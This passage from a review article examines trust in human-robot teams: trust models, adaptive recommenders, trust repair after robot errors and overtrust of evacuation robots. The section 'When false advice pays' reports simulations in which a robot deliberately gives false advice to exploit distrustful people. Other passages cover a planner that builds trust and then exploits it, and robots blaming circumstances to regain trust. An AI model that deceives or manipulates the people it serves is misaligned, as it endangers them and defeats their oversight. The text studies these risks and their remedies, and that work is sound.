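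*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three types among 45 people who each searched 100 houses in an early version of the armoured-robot task. The typical error was larger, at 0.127. The people whose trust stayed low had expected less of automation before they began. A planner that relies on this model can do little to raise their trust, and it will often misjudge the people whose trust swings.

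### Right about the gunman, wrong for the person

The tally depends on what counts as a success. In Guo and Yang's data, a drone succeeded if its report matched the facts. In 2022, Bhat and colleagues instead counted a recommendation as a success if following it turned out better for the person than doing the opposite. "Better" depends on the person's priorities, which the model represents as a weight on health, w, and a weight on time, 1 − w.

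In the 2024 chapter's simulation, an injury and a delay each carry a penalty of 10 points before weighting. If the recommender advises using the armoured robot and there is a gunman inside, a soldier whose weight on health is 0.7 loses 3 points for the delay instead of 7 for an injury, so the advice was good. A soldier whose weight on health is 0.2 loses 8 points for the delay, when the injury would have taken only 2. That soldier counts the advice as a failure and trusts the recommender less, even though it was right about the gunman.

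Even a recommender that shares the person's priorities can lose trust in this way, because it has to give its advice before anyone knows what is inside. With these costs, a soldier whose weight on health is 0.8 should use the armoured robot whenever the chance of a threat is above 25 percent. At a site where the chance is 30 percent, the right advice is to use it, but seven times in ten there will be no gunman and the soldier will count the advice as a failure. In Bhat and colleagues' simulation, trust was generally low when the person and the recommender were both extremely averse to injury, because the recommender seemed too cautious. When priorities differed, the simulated person's trust suffered mainly in towns where threats were common.

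The recommender infers a person's priorities from their choices, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a probability for each weight the person might give to health and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every choice.

Suppose the recommender assigns equal probability to a soldier being cautious or hurried, and it advises going in without the armoured robot. Without advice, a cautious soldier would do this 20 percent of the time and a hurried one 70 percent. If trust is 0.5, a cautious soldier would refuse the advice with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and a hurried one with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A refusal therefore raises the estimated chance that the soldier is cautious from 50 to 73 percent, while compliance lowers it to 41 percent. If trust were 0.9, compliance would lower it only to 49 percent, so the recommender gets very little information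 about the priorities of someone who nearly always complies.

### Two experiments with 54 students

Bhat and Shi report two experiments at the University of Michigan, one with 30 students and one with 24. Each student completed three 40-site missions, one with each of three recommenders. The first kept its own fixed priorities and assumed that the student shared them. The second estimated the student's priorities to predict trust and compliance, but still pursued its own. The third adopted the student's estimated priorities as its own.

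In the first experiment, the recommenders started with an estimate of how people weigh health against time, based on earlier participants from the same student population, most of whom cared more about health. In the second, they started with every weighting equally likely.

| Average per mission | Fixed priorities | Learns, keeps own priorities | Adopts the student's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
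| **Good starting estimate (30 people)** | | | |
| Trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting estimate (24 people)** | | | |
| Trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Performance combined the remaining health and time, weighted by the priorities each student stated before the mission. It did not differ significantly between recommenders in either experiment.

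Adapting made no significant difference to trust or compliance when the starting estimate was good, because the recommender already had roughly the right priorities. But the students were less willing to rely on the adaptive recommender in future than on the fixed one (3.70 against 4.34 out of 7). Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive recommender's small adjustments made it harder to predict.

When the starting estimate of users' priorities was uninformed, adapting greatly increased trust and compliance, but the adaptive recommender was compared with weak alternatives. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), a 12-person study with the same design, explains that the uninformed estimate also set the priorities of the two recommenders that did not adapt, so they kept an arbitrary weighting for the whole mission. A fixed recommender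 with the average student's priorities, as in the first experiment, earned at least as much trust (0.73) as the adaptive one did in the second (0.65). The groups were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that studying a few dozen typical users beforehand may work as well as adapting to each one.

The adaptive recommender learned to recommend what students were going to do anyway, so the rise from 28 to 36 recommendations followed does not show that they deferred to it more. They acted in much the same way with all three recommenders. According to the 2024 chapter, which reports the second experiment again, the screen showed the drone's threat estimate, which was usually enough for students to decide for themselves. The adaptive recommender therefore raised q as well as t in the formula. With it, average workload ratings fell from 38 to 31 and students felt less frustrated,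 but an adviser that mostly agrees with a person is unlikely to catch that person's mistakes.

The US Air Force funded the research, and Michigan Engineering (2024) names national security and healthcare among the fields where such work could strengthen human-robot partnerships. These fields often have rules about acceptable risk, so an army might not want its recommender to adopt the priorities of a soldier who would risk being shot at to save 15 seconds.

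### When false advice pays

A robot that can predict compliance can also exploit it. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a 15-site search in which a person had to decide whether to wear protective gear. They compared two assumptions about people who do not trust the robot: that they ignore its advice and use their own judgement ("disuse"), or that they do the opposite of what it recommends ("reverse psychology").

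Under the second assumption, the robot can earn a higher reward by giving false advice. At a site with a 90 percent chance of a threat, the simulation deducts an average of about 60 points if the person wears the gear and 100 if they don't. If trust is 0.2 and the robot honestly recommends the gear, the person wears it 20 percent of the time, and the expected penalty is 92 points. If the robot recommends leaving the gear off, the person wears it 80 percent of the time, and the expected penalty falls to 68 points.

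The false advice also lowers the person's trust in the robot, which makes the person even more likely to do the opposite next time. A robot that plans ahead can therefore benefit from keeping trust low. In the simulation, a failure changed trust twice as much as a success, so the best policy included some deliberately bad advice even when trust was slightly above 0.5. From there, the robot could get the person to reliably do the opposite of its advice sooner than it could get the person to reliably follow it.

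The robot's deception followed from a reward that counted only health and time, together with an assumption about how people behave; nobody programmed the robot to deceive. The evidence for that assumption is thin, because Guo and colleagues cite reports of reverse psychology between people, not between people and robots. When a person has only two options, refusing the robot's advice out of spite looks the same as refusing it out of independent judgement, so a robot would need many choices to tell the two apart.

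People can also use the same kind of model to do harm. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested two ways for an artificial adviser to time its lies, one of which used an adapted Beta trust model. Both lowered the quiz scores of three-person teams.

### Do the remedies work?

Guo and colleagues' first remedy is a bonus for each recommendation that matches the facts and so builds trust. The bonus is larger for sites early in the plan, to encourage the robot to earn trust first and concentrate on the mission later. These are the results when the robot's sensing was accurate and trust started low, at 0.33 (scores closer to zero are better):

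| The robot assumes distrustful people will | Trust bonus | Score if they do the opposite | Score if they use their own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | No | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Do the opposite | Yes | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Use their own judgement | No | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

The bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35, barely above its starting level. If people really were contrary, it also lowered the team's score by 65 points. When trust started high, at 0.67, the bonus hardly reduced the score, but there was also less manipulation to prevent. The bonus also shrinks too soon. In a 15-site plan, it falls from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last, where the robot went back to giving false advice to people who distrusted it.

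Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, give a method for building a bonus that reduces expected task reward by no more than ε, a limit the designer chooses. The bonus at each site is the change in a score attached to the person's state of trust, adjusted for the planner's discounting of later rewards. When the bonuses are added up, all the scores except the first and last cancel out, so limiting how much the last score can vary limits the loss.

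With the chosen score, the total is a fixed amount plus ε/N for each correct recommendation, where N is the number of sites, so it is possible to estimate how strongly a given ε encourages honesty. At the first site in the simulation, the chance of a threat was 6 percent, and the honest advice was to leave the gear off. Wearing it would have lost about 38 more points on average. If there are 15 sites and the effect on later ones is ignored, an ε of 30 adds 2 points for each correct recommendation, and false advice still gives the robot a better expected score whenever trust is below about 0.48. Raising ε to 300 adds 20 points for each correct recommendation and lowers that threshold to about 0.27.

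Their own results, which do take later sites into account, show the same pattern. The robot gave honest advice in more states of trust as ε increased, but not in all of them even at 300. Entire missions with the same costs scored between about −700 and −880 in the 2021 simulation, so a designer would have to accept a possible loss equal to more than a third of a mission's score and still would not have ruled out deliberate bad advice.

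Guo and colleagues also describe a version that steers trust towards a chosen level instead of raising it as far as possible, which fits the goal of calibration better. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) similarly proposes moving from repairing trust to "trust satisficing", or settling for what is good enough. But in the Beta model, only a failure can lower trust, so a robot with an overtrusting partner would earn a bonus for giving a wrong recommendation. The robot could discourage blind reliance more safely by stating its confidence, as the cadets' robots did.

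The third remedy is to assume that distrustful people use their own judgement. Under the compliance formula, a person then takes an action with probability t + (1 − t)q if the robot recommends it, and (1 − t)q if the robot recommends the other action. Recommending an action therefore raises its probability by exactly t, so the robot gains nothing at that site by deceptively recommending an action it does not want. In the table, this assumption gives the highest final trust, and also the best score if it is true. It does badly only if people are contrary.

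Bhat and colleagues write that this protection also holds only as long as the robot and the person have the same priorities. If the robot gives more weight to saving time than the soldier does, it could build trust by recommending the armoured robot at a few sites where it calculates that the delay isn't worthwhile. It could then use that trust to send the soldier into a riskier site unprotected. Bhat and Shi describe a similar planner by Zahedi and colleagues, which chooses behaviour that people find trustworthy when trust is low and switches to what it calculates is best once trust is high. If the robot adopts the person's priorities, it has no reason to build trust in this way, but it also adopts any bad priorities the person has.

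These remedies reduce the robot's incentive to give false advice but don't forbid it, and the size of the reduction depends on a model of human behaviour that may be wrong. Under a stricter design, the robot could recommend only what its own estimates favour, but could still use the trust model for other choices, such as when to explain itself. In the Michigan work, the evidence that a robot will manipulate people without anyone intending it comes only from simulations. The recommender in the 2022 experiment assumed that people were contrary and had a trust bonus, but Bhat and colleagues reported how trust changed, not how often the advice went against the recommender's own estimate.

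### Asking for help and other recent designs

A robot can also use a trust model to decide when to ask for help. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot arm that collected objects from shelves. The team gained 3 points if the robot succeeded alone and lost 4 if it failed. It gained 1 point if the robot asked the person to take over by teleoperation, and nothing if the person interrupted without being asked.

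They estimated from 33 people's choices that supervisors let the robot attempt a difficult object 94 percent of the time when trust was high and 43 percent when it was low. The robot succeeded at 75 percent of difficult objects, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. Interruptions reduced this to about 1.18 points when trust was high and 0.54 when it was low, while asking for help was always worth 1. The best policy was to ask for help with difficult objects unless the chance that trust was high exceeded 73 percent. Attempting and asking are worth the same on a single turn at that threshold, so the policy makes sense even without any plan to build trust.

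In a test with 18 other people, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with a robot that ignored trust and never asked. Average trust was also higher afterwards (50.7 against 44.9). Part of the gain came from the scoring, because people did the same work after a request or an interruption but earned a point only after a request. Still, the robot avoided interruptions without lying to anyone.

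Estimates like these may not carry over to other settings. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated an 82 percent chance that a person began with high trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a similar model to 16 online participants and estimated a 94 percent chance that a person began with low trust, possibly because the participants had seen the robot fail in practice trials. A planner tuned on the first group would greatly overestimate the second group's initial trust.

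Other recent work supports the Michigan finding that a wrong guess about priorities does damage. In simulated trials in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a robot surprised its partner more when it misjudged the partner's appetite for risk. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) used a large language model to plan a robot's actions and infer what its partner was trying to do. In a small pilot, average trust rose from 68.6 before the experiment to 84.9 with this planner and to 81.1 with a version that lacked the full design. It fell to 57.1 with a policy trained in advance by reinforcement learning. The choice of planner therefore affected trust much more than the explicit model of the partner's goal did.

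*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), a planner for automated driving, makes the conflict between influence and trust explicit. When a car negotiates a lane change, a setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight the planner gives to influencing the other driver's beliefs and how much to keeping that driver's trust. The planner keeps the risk of collision out of this trade-off and under a strict limit. A recommender for soldiers could likewise make honest advice a strict requirement, whatever the balance between influence and trust.

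## Search robots that err, refuse or change the plan

The Michigan trust models are based on a robot's successes and failures, but people on a mission also react to how the robot accounts for a failure. They may even lose trust in a robot that did the right thing if they don't know why it did it. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, and the University of Bristol have tracked trust during simulated missions in which a robot disappoints its teammate. Much of their work is on trust repair, which is anything a robot says or does after a failure to restore trust. In 2021, Esther Kox of TNO and three co-authors tested explanations and expressions of regret from an artificial teammate, and found that the two together could restore trust significantly. In the group's later experiments, robots change the plan or take a risk on purpose.

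### A change of route

In a 2024 study by Kox and colleagues, 82 people, mostly university students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual mission toward a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. On the way they counted barrels that might be bombs. They had seen the planned route on video and walked it with the robot in a training mission, crossing a river by a bridge. In the main mission, the robot turned off this route. Half of the participants heard a reason: "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." The others heard no explanation. At the riverbed, half of each group read that the team had crossed and arrived two minutes early. The rest read that quicksand had blocked the way and the team had missed the drop.

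Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a seven-point scale four times during the mission. Trust fell when the robot left the route in silence and held steady when it gave a reason, leaving the groups 1.2 points apart. The gap narrowed to 1.0 just before the outcome and 0.8 after it. By then the outcome made a bigger difference, with people whose mission succeeded rating the robot 1.6 points higher than people whose mission failed. Kox and colleagues had expected the explanation to limit the loss of trust after a failure, but failure reduced trust by about the same amount with or without it. The robot's four short messages did not raise reported workload or make people worse at counting barrels.

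The explanation protected trust in a bad decision as well as a good one. Participants heard the same sentence whether or not the riverbed turned out to be passable, and just before the outcome, those about to fail trusted the robot about as much as those about to succeed. They knew the robot's reason, but to judge whether that reason was sound, they would have needed to know how the robot had detected the dry river and how sure it was.

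The experiment has other weaknesses. The robot that explained itself spoke throughout the mission and the other never spoke, so the voice alone may have helped, although it made no difference in training, when everything went to plan. By chance, people in the successful missions also rated the robot as more benevolent before it left the route. Everyone had to stay close to the robot, so nobody could show distrust by taking the bridge. Kox and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask permission before it departs from a plan, or that the team should agree beforehand when it may do so, either of which would give a person the chance to stop a bad detour.

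### An error or a deliberate risk

A robot can also endanger its teammate because it has weighed safety against speed. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared this with an ordinary error. Its 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, scouted a virtual forest and village behind a partner who could detect explosives. The partner was a soldier for half of the participants and a four-legged robot for the other half. An experimenter in the next room controlled both.

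The partner's first instruction steered the participant safely around an explosive. After the second, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. The partner then accounted for it. In one mission it admitted to having given wrong advice and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it explained that it had advised the quickest route because the team was losing time. Each participant heard both accounts, in varying order. The average ratings, on a five-point scale, were:

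| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner blamed a weak sensor** | | | |
| Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Partner had chosen speed** | | | |
| Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels after the error, but after the choice, integrity hardly changed and benevolence fell further. The pattern was the same for the soldier and the robot, which surprised Kox and colleagues because earlier research had found that people judge machines more harshly than humans for mistakes. They note that both partners were characters on a screen, which may have hidden a difference that people would feel beside a real robot.

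The drop in perceived benevolence seems reasonable, because participants have just learned that their partner put speed ahead of safety and will probably do so again. A robot's designers set such priorities, much as designers set the reward weights of the scout robot in the building search. Kox and colleagues recommend telling people about these priorities before the mission. They also note that soldiers might react less strongly than the students did, because soldiers may have learned to put the mission first.

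The rise in ability ratings is harder to justify. Participants gave the last rating before they knew whether the partner's third instruction was right, so they had no new evidence that it could find explosives. Some evidently did not count the sensor as part of the partner. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." But a person walking behind a robot is in equal danger whether its sensor or its reasoning fails. Kox and colleagues suggest that the admission of fault worked as an apology, consistent with the earlier findings on regret. Participants may instead have simply calmed down. They all received an account, and ability ratings recovered by a similar amount after both accounts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the words from that of a few quiet minutes.

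Telling people beforehand that advice could be wrong may be more useful than explaining an error afterwards. Kox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which an adviser stated how certain it was, for example that it detected danger "with 80% certainty". Trust was generally higher with such statements and fell less after wrong advice.

### Robots that do not come when called

Rescuers often have to work with robots and people they have never met. Such teams are held together by what organisation researchers call swift trust, a provisional trust based on first impressions and on what people already believe about whoever sent their new teammates. Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues studied it on a floor of a former department store in Bristol for *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024). They recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter,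 all with limited or no experience with robots. Each person searched about 200 square metres for imaginary gas leaks with two small wheeled robots. The participants believed the robots were autonomous, but two experimenters were driving them.

The participant scanned codes that stood for gas valves. Five valves were safe and worth one point each. The other five were damaged and worth five points each, but only if the participant called a robot over and waited for it to scan a second code. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding between the third and sixth minutes. A message warned of a possible communications problem, and anyone who called a robot read that it was unavailable.

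| Average per person | Robots always responded | Three-minute interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the two robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |
| Tasks completed with a robot | 4.9 | 4.4 |

After the search, people who had experienced the interruption trusted the robots significantly less than the others. Their ratings of the robots' integrity, and of whether the robots acted as part of the team, also changed for the worse compared with the others' ratings. But they completed nearly as many joint tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. People needed a robot to earn most of the points, so those who had lost trust in the robots still went back to them once the robots responded.

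In interviews, some participants said they had taken the robots' silence for selfishness or rudeness, while others had assumed the robots were busy with something more important. One first suspected a technical fault and began to doubt the robots' integrity only after three or four failed calls. Participants also disagreed about how far to trust the robots once they worked again. One said that broken trust was gone for good. Another would return only to "half trust", because the robot might cut out again for a long time. This is close to calibrated trust, since the participant had learned something lasting about the robot's reliability and adjusted to it.

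The interruption in Bristol was a plain failure, but a robot may also have a good reason not to come. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, put this case into a firefighting computer game lasting about 20 minutes. Their 38 players, 24 of them recruited online, searched a burning building and could put out some of the fires only with a robot's help. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was leading someone out of the building, and it came 30 seconds later. Half of the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The game asked for a trust rating from 1 to 10 at nine points:

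| Average trust (1–10) | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Last rating before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| At the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The robot's reason for refusing did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but by the end, players who had read it had regained almost all the trust they had lost, compared with about half for the others. In Kox and colleagues' 2024 mission, by contrast, an explanation prevented any drop. The results may differ because the detour in that mission did not at first require anything of the participant, whereas the firefighting robot left its teammate alone with a fire. Webb and colleagues suggest that players reacted emotionally to the refusal and thought about the reason later.

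A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Trust fell by almost the same amount in both groups, by 6.35 points among players who read "I'm busy" and by 5.79 points among those who read the reason. Webb and colleagues treat the first fall as a real decline and the second as a sign of recovery because only the first was statistically significant (p = 0.047 against 0.090), but a difference in p-values between two groups of 19 is not evidence that the groups differ. Ratings of the robot's integrity and teamwork do favour the explanation, since they rose among players who read the reason and fell among the others.

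### What a squad robot should report

The US Army Research Laboratory has tested having robots report their reasoning all the time, using simulated robots that accompany soldiers on foot. Its researchers divide what a robot can report into three levels: what it is doing, why it is doing it, and what it expects to happen next, including how uncertain it is.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students each watched one of three displays as a small ground vehicle travelled with a squad. The simplest showed the state of the vehicle's battery, sensors, mechanics and radio. Another added the conditions affecting these, such as rough terrain or enemy jamming. The most detailed also forecast the vehicle's state at the end of the route and marked which hazards were uncertain.

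On one questionnaire, trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 with the middle display and fell slightly with the other two. The overall difference was just significant (p = 0.045), but no two displays differed significantly from each other, and a second questionnaire given before and after the task showed no such effect. The students who had the forecasts mostly ignored them. Asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 named the vehicle's current state, and nobody named the forecasts or the uncertainty markings. Boyce and colleagues regard the study as a pilot because it had only 15 people per display. It could not test calibration, because the students only watched and answered questions and never had to decide whether to rely on the vehicle. The cadets in the building search made good use of a stated confidence, perhaps because it bore directly on a choice they had to make within seconds.

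Reporting can also take attention away from danger. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022), 32 people aged 18 to 26 took part in a simulated cordon and search, in which one part of a team searches a building while another guards the surroundings. The robot searched while the participant watched the road, identified people and vehicles, and answered when the robot asked whether it had understood correctly who was approaching. The robot then told 17 of the participants whether it agreed with each answer, while for the other 15 the exchange ended with their answer.

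Reported trust was no different when the robot gave the final response, but performance was worse. Participants correctly identified 58.8 percent of the people in the area, compared with 73.0 percent when their own answer ended the exchange. When traffic was heavy, they took an average of 6.0 seconds to identify a dangerous person instead of 4.0. Their eye movements also suggested a heavier mental load, although participants did not report one. Wright and colleagues think the robot's feedback may have made people feel more competent and so hidden the effort.

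The evidence is tentative. The difference in identification was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the researchers relied on the size of the effects because their groups were too small for the usual tests. The two-second difference was significant (p = 0.022), but it was one of many comparisons. The robot's disagreement also had no consequences in the simulation, so participants had little reason to trust it less for disagreeing. Still, the main drawback of the extra messages was that people took their eyes off the road, and a trust questionnaire would not have shown this.

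### When repair is a mistake

In most of these experiments, a return of trust counts as a success, but a team's safety depends on whether the robot deserves that trust. The firefighting robot deserved it, because it had left its teammate for a good reason and then worked as well as before. A player who stopped calling it would have lost a useful partner because of a misunderstanding.

The guide with the weak sensor is a different case because its sensor was still weak after it apologized. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 stretches of path hide an explosive and that the guide never raises a false alarm. A participant who believes that the guide detects 95 percent of explosives would expect it to call 905 stretches clear, 5 of them wrongly, a risk of about 0.6 percent. If the sensor detects only half of the explosives, the guide will call 950 stretches clear, 50 of them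 wrongly, a risk of about 5.3 percent. Someone who learns that the sensor is too weak should therefore consider a stretch that the guide calls clear nearly ten times as likely to be dangerous as before. The guide's words raised the ratings in the experiment, but they are a good reason to slow down, check the path by other means or replace the guide.

Kox and colleagues' participants still rated the guide's ability a full point below its starting level, so they had not entirely forgotten the explosion. One success and one failure are too little evidence to say what the right rating would have been. Participants had to follow the guide whatever they thought of it, so the study could not show whether the apology would have led them to follow the next wrong instruction. Kox and colleagues describe losing trust after a malfunction as logical and useful, and see trust repair as a remedy for people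 who trust too little.

Choosing a repair by how much trust it restores can also reward dishonesty. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot that had departed from a person's directions restored the most trust when it blamed external circumstances, and the least when it blamed its own integrity. A designer who looked only at trust scores would have the robot blame circumstances every time, whether or not they were the cause. The firefighting players could not easily have caught such a robot lying, because they had only its word that someone needed help.

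Attempts to repair trust are not very dependable. The cadets' robots promised to learn from their mistakes, but this had no significant effect on trust. According to a review by Esterwood and Robert that Webb and Hunt summarise, apologies work better soon after the failure, explanations work less well when the failure is severe, and no method is clearly best. When Esterwood and Robert had a robot fail repeatedly, none of the repairs they tried fully restored trust. This makes trust hard to maximise, but it is sensible to stay wary of a robot that keeps failing.

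A better reason to restore trust is that the robot has changed or the team has learned something new about it. For example, a technician may have replaced the sensor, or a camera image may confirm that the river is dry. If neither has happened, the robot can still help by reporting which ability has failed and which advice depends on that ability. The team may then trust that function less without losing trust in the others. Lee and See recommend this kind of trust, which they call functional specificity.

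### Enough trust for the mission

Webb and Hunt propose trust satisficing, in which the level of trust that is good enough changes during a mission. A person may trust a robot enough to let it map an empty building but not enough to let it move among injured people. When trust doesn't match the task, Webb and Hunt say the team can build trust, dampen it by warning of the robot's limits, or give a person more control so that the task requires less trust.

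Much of the work would happen before the mission, when the team would agree on how much autonomy the robot has in each kind of situation and what would change that. For instance, an unreliable drone flying near civilians would have to hand control to a person, while a slow rover in an empty building could operate by itself. A robot that had to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian leave would pass the decision to a human teammate. During the mission, software would estimate trust from people's behaviour, because people fighting a fire can't stop to fill in a questionnaire. Afterwards, the team would use the recorded data to work out whether different actions would have gone better.

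Reducing the autonomy of an unreliable robot is the most promising part of the proposal, because it limits the harm from a bad decision even if people still trust the robot too much or too little. If the guide with the weak sensor had to stop and let a person check each stretch of path, an overtrusting teammate would be safer than after any apology from the robot. These checks would take up the person's time and attention, which are scarce in a search.

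However, "good enough" trust needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because a team may trust a robot enough to cooperate smoothly and still trust it more than its reliability justifies. Webb and Hunt's warnings are meant to prevent this, but someone or something must first recognise that the task is beyond the robot's abilities. A robot with an undetected fault, like the scout with the broken camera, could not be relied on to give the warning when it was needed.

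Measuring trust from behaviour is also difficult. Webb and Hunt suggest tracking how often people delegate tasks, override the robot or keep their distance from it, and how closely their movements match the robot's. In the Bristol search, changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. But software that measured trust by delegation or closeness would have given wrong results. People delegated nearly as many tasks after losing trust, because they needed the points, and they stayed closer to one of the two robots in both conditions, apparently because it happened to be going their way.

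Webb and Hunt have not yet tested their framework as a whole. A fair test would include a robot that really is unreliable and a person who is free to ignore it, and would measure wrong decisions as well as trust.

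## People who follow a robot that is wrong: evacuation and threat identification

Several experiments have paired people with an unreliable robot that they were free to ignore. In the best-known experiment, which staged a fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology, everyone in the main group followed a guide robot, although half of them had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

### A guide robot in a smoke-filled building

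In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had each volunteer follow a robot to a conference room. The volunteers, mostly of college age, thought they had come to read an article and answer questions about it. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which took an obviously roundabout route for half of the 26 people in the main experiment.

Once the volunteer was in the room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot again, now lit with red lights and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had come in through. All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it fail. Thirteen is a small number, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If half of all people would abandon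 a robot after such a failure, the probability that all 13 would follow it is about 1 in 8,000.

When the researchers asked why, several people mentioned the robot's large sign, which lit up during the evacuation and read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT". They felt that the sign made the robot more legitimate, according to *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017).

Another 16 people took part in smaller trials of other failures. In some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In others, during the emergency, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Research & Development World reports that 37 of the 42 people across all the trials followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. The five who did not follow it must therefore have been in the smaller trials. The Georgia Tech Research Institute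 reports that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and that some still headed for the dark room even though furniture blocked it.

The main experiment shows that people still followed the robot after it had failed earlier, but it doesn't show that they would follow one into danger. There was an exit at the back, and the smoke was in the hallway they had come through, so some people might have avoided the familiar route even without a robot. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because the robot's advice was visibly bad, but very few people were tested in that situation.

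Robinette, Li and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning" (quoted in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, The Christian Science Monitor). No robot can work perfectly, and the scout with the broken camera could not have indicated that it was malfunctioning.

### Why failure mattered more in a maze

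The result surprised the researchers because simulations had suggested otherwise. *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* (Robinette, 2012) reported the first simulation, in which 15 volunteers were tested in a virtual building and only a third followed the robot every time. Larger experiments followed on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments in which people had to find the exit of an office-like maze in two rounds, choosing before each round whether to have a robot guide. The robot either went straight to the exit, found it only after a long detour, or stopped in a corner where there was no exit.

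In one experiment, with 106 people, a $1 bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the other, with 129 people, an on-screen alarm announced an emergency, and anyone still inside after 60 seconds "died". These are the second-round choices of people who had used the robot in the first round, 30 with a good robot and 60 with a failed one in each experiment:

| | Used the robot again | Said they trusted it |
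|---|---|---|
| **Cash bonus** | | |
| Robot had gone straight to the exit | 83% | 80% |
| Robot had failed | 70% | 40% |
| **Simulated emergency** | | |
| Robot had gone straight to the exit | 97% | 90% |
| Robot had failed | 50% | 35% |

It made no difference whether the robot had taken a detour or never reached the exit. In the bonus version, many people used a robot they did not trust, often out of curiosity or because they thought poor help was better than none. In the emergency version, half of them stopped using it, which was sensible because they had read in the instructions that about half of people survived without a robot.

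Georgia Tech's researchers suggested that nobody gave up on the robot in the real building because it became an authority figure under the time pressure of a realistic emergency. The lit sign does not fully explain the result, because the robot in the emergency maze also had a sign and waving arms. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said in the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) that people overestimate what robots know.

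The type of failure probably mattered too. In the maze, the robot failed to find the exit, the same task it was about to repeat, whereas in the building it had failed to find a conference room. A person could reasonably suppose that an emergency robot that couldn't find a conference room still had the exits in its memory. This would be an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity, though here there was no evidence that the robot's emergency function was any better.

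A later simulation supports this explanation. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, copied the order of events in the real building: a robot led online participants to a virtual meeting room, with or without mistakes, and then an emergency began. Either one robot led the person all the way out, or several robots stood along the route and pointed. In some versions, a crowd ran in the opposite direction. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, gives the share of people who followed:

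| | One robot leads | Several robots point |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

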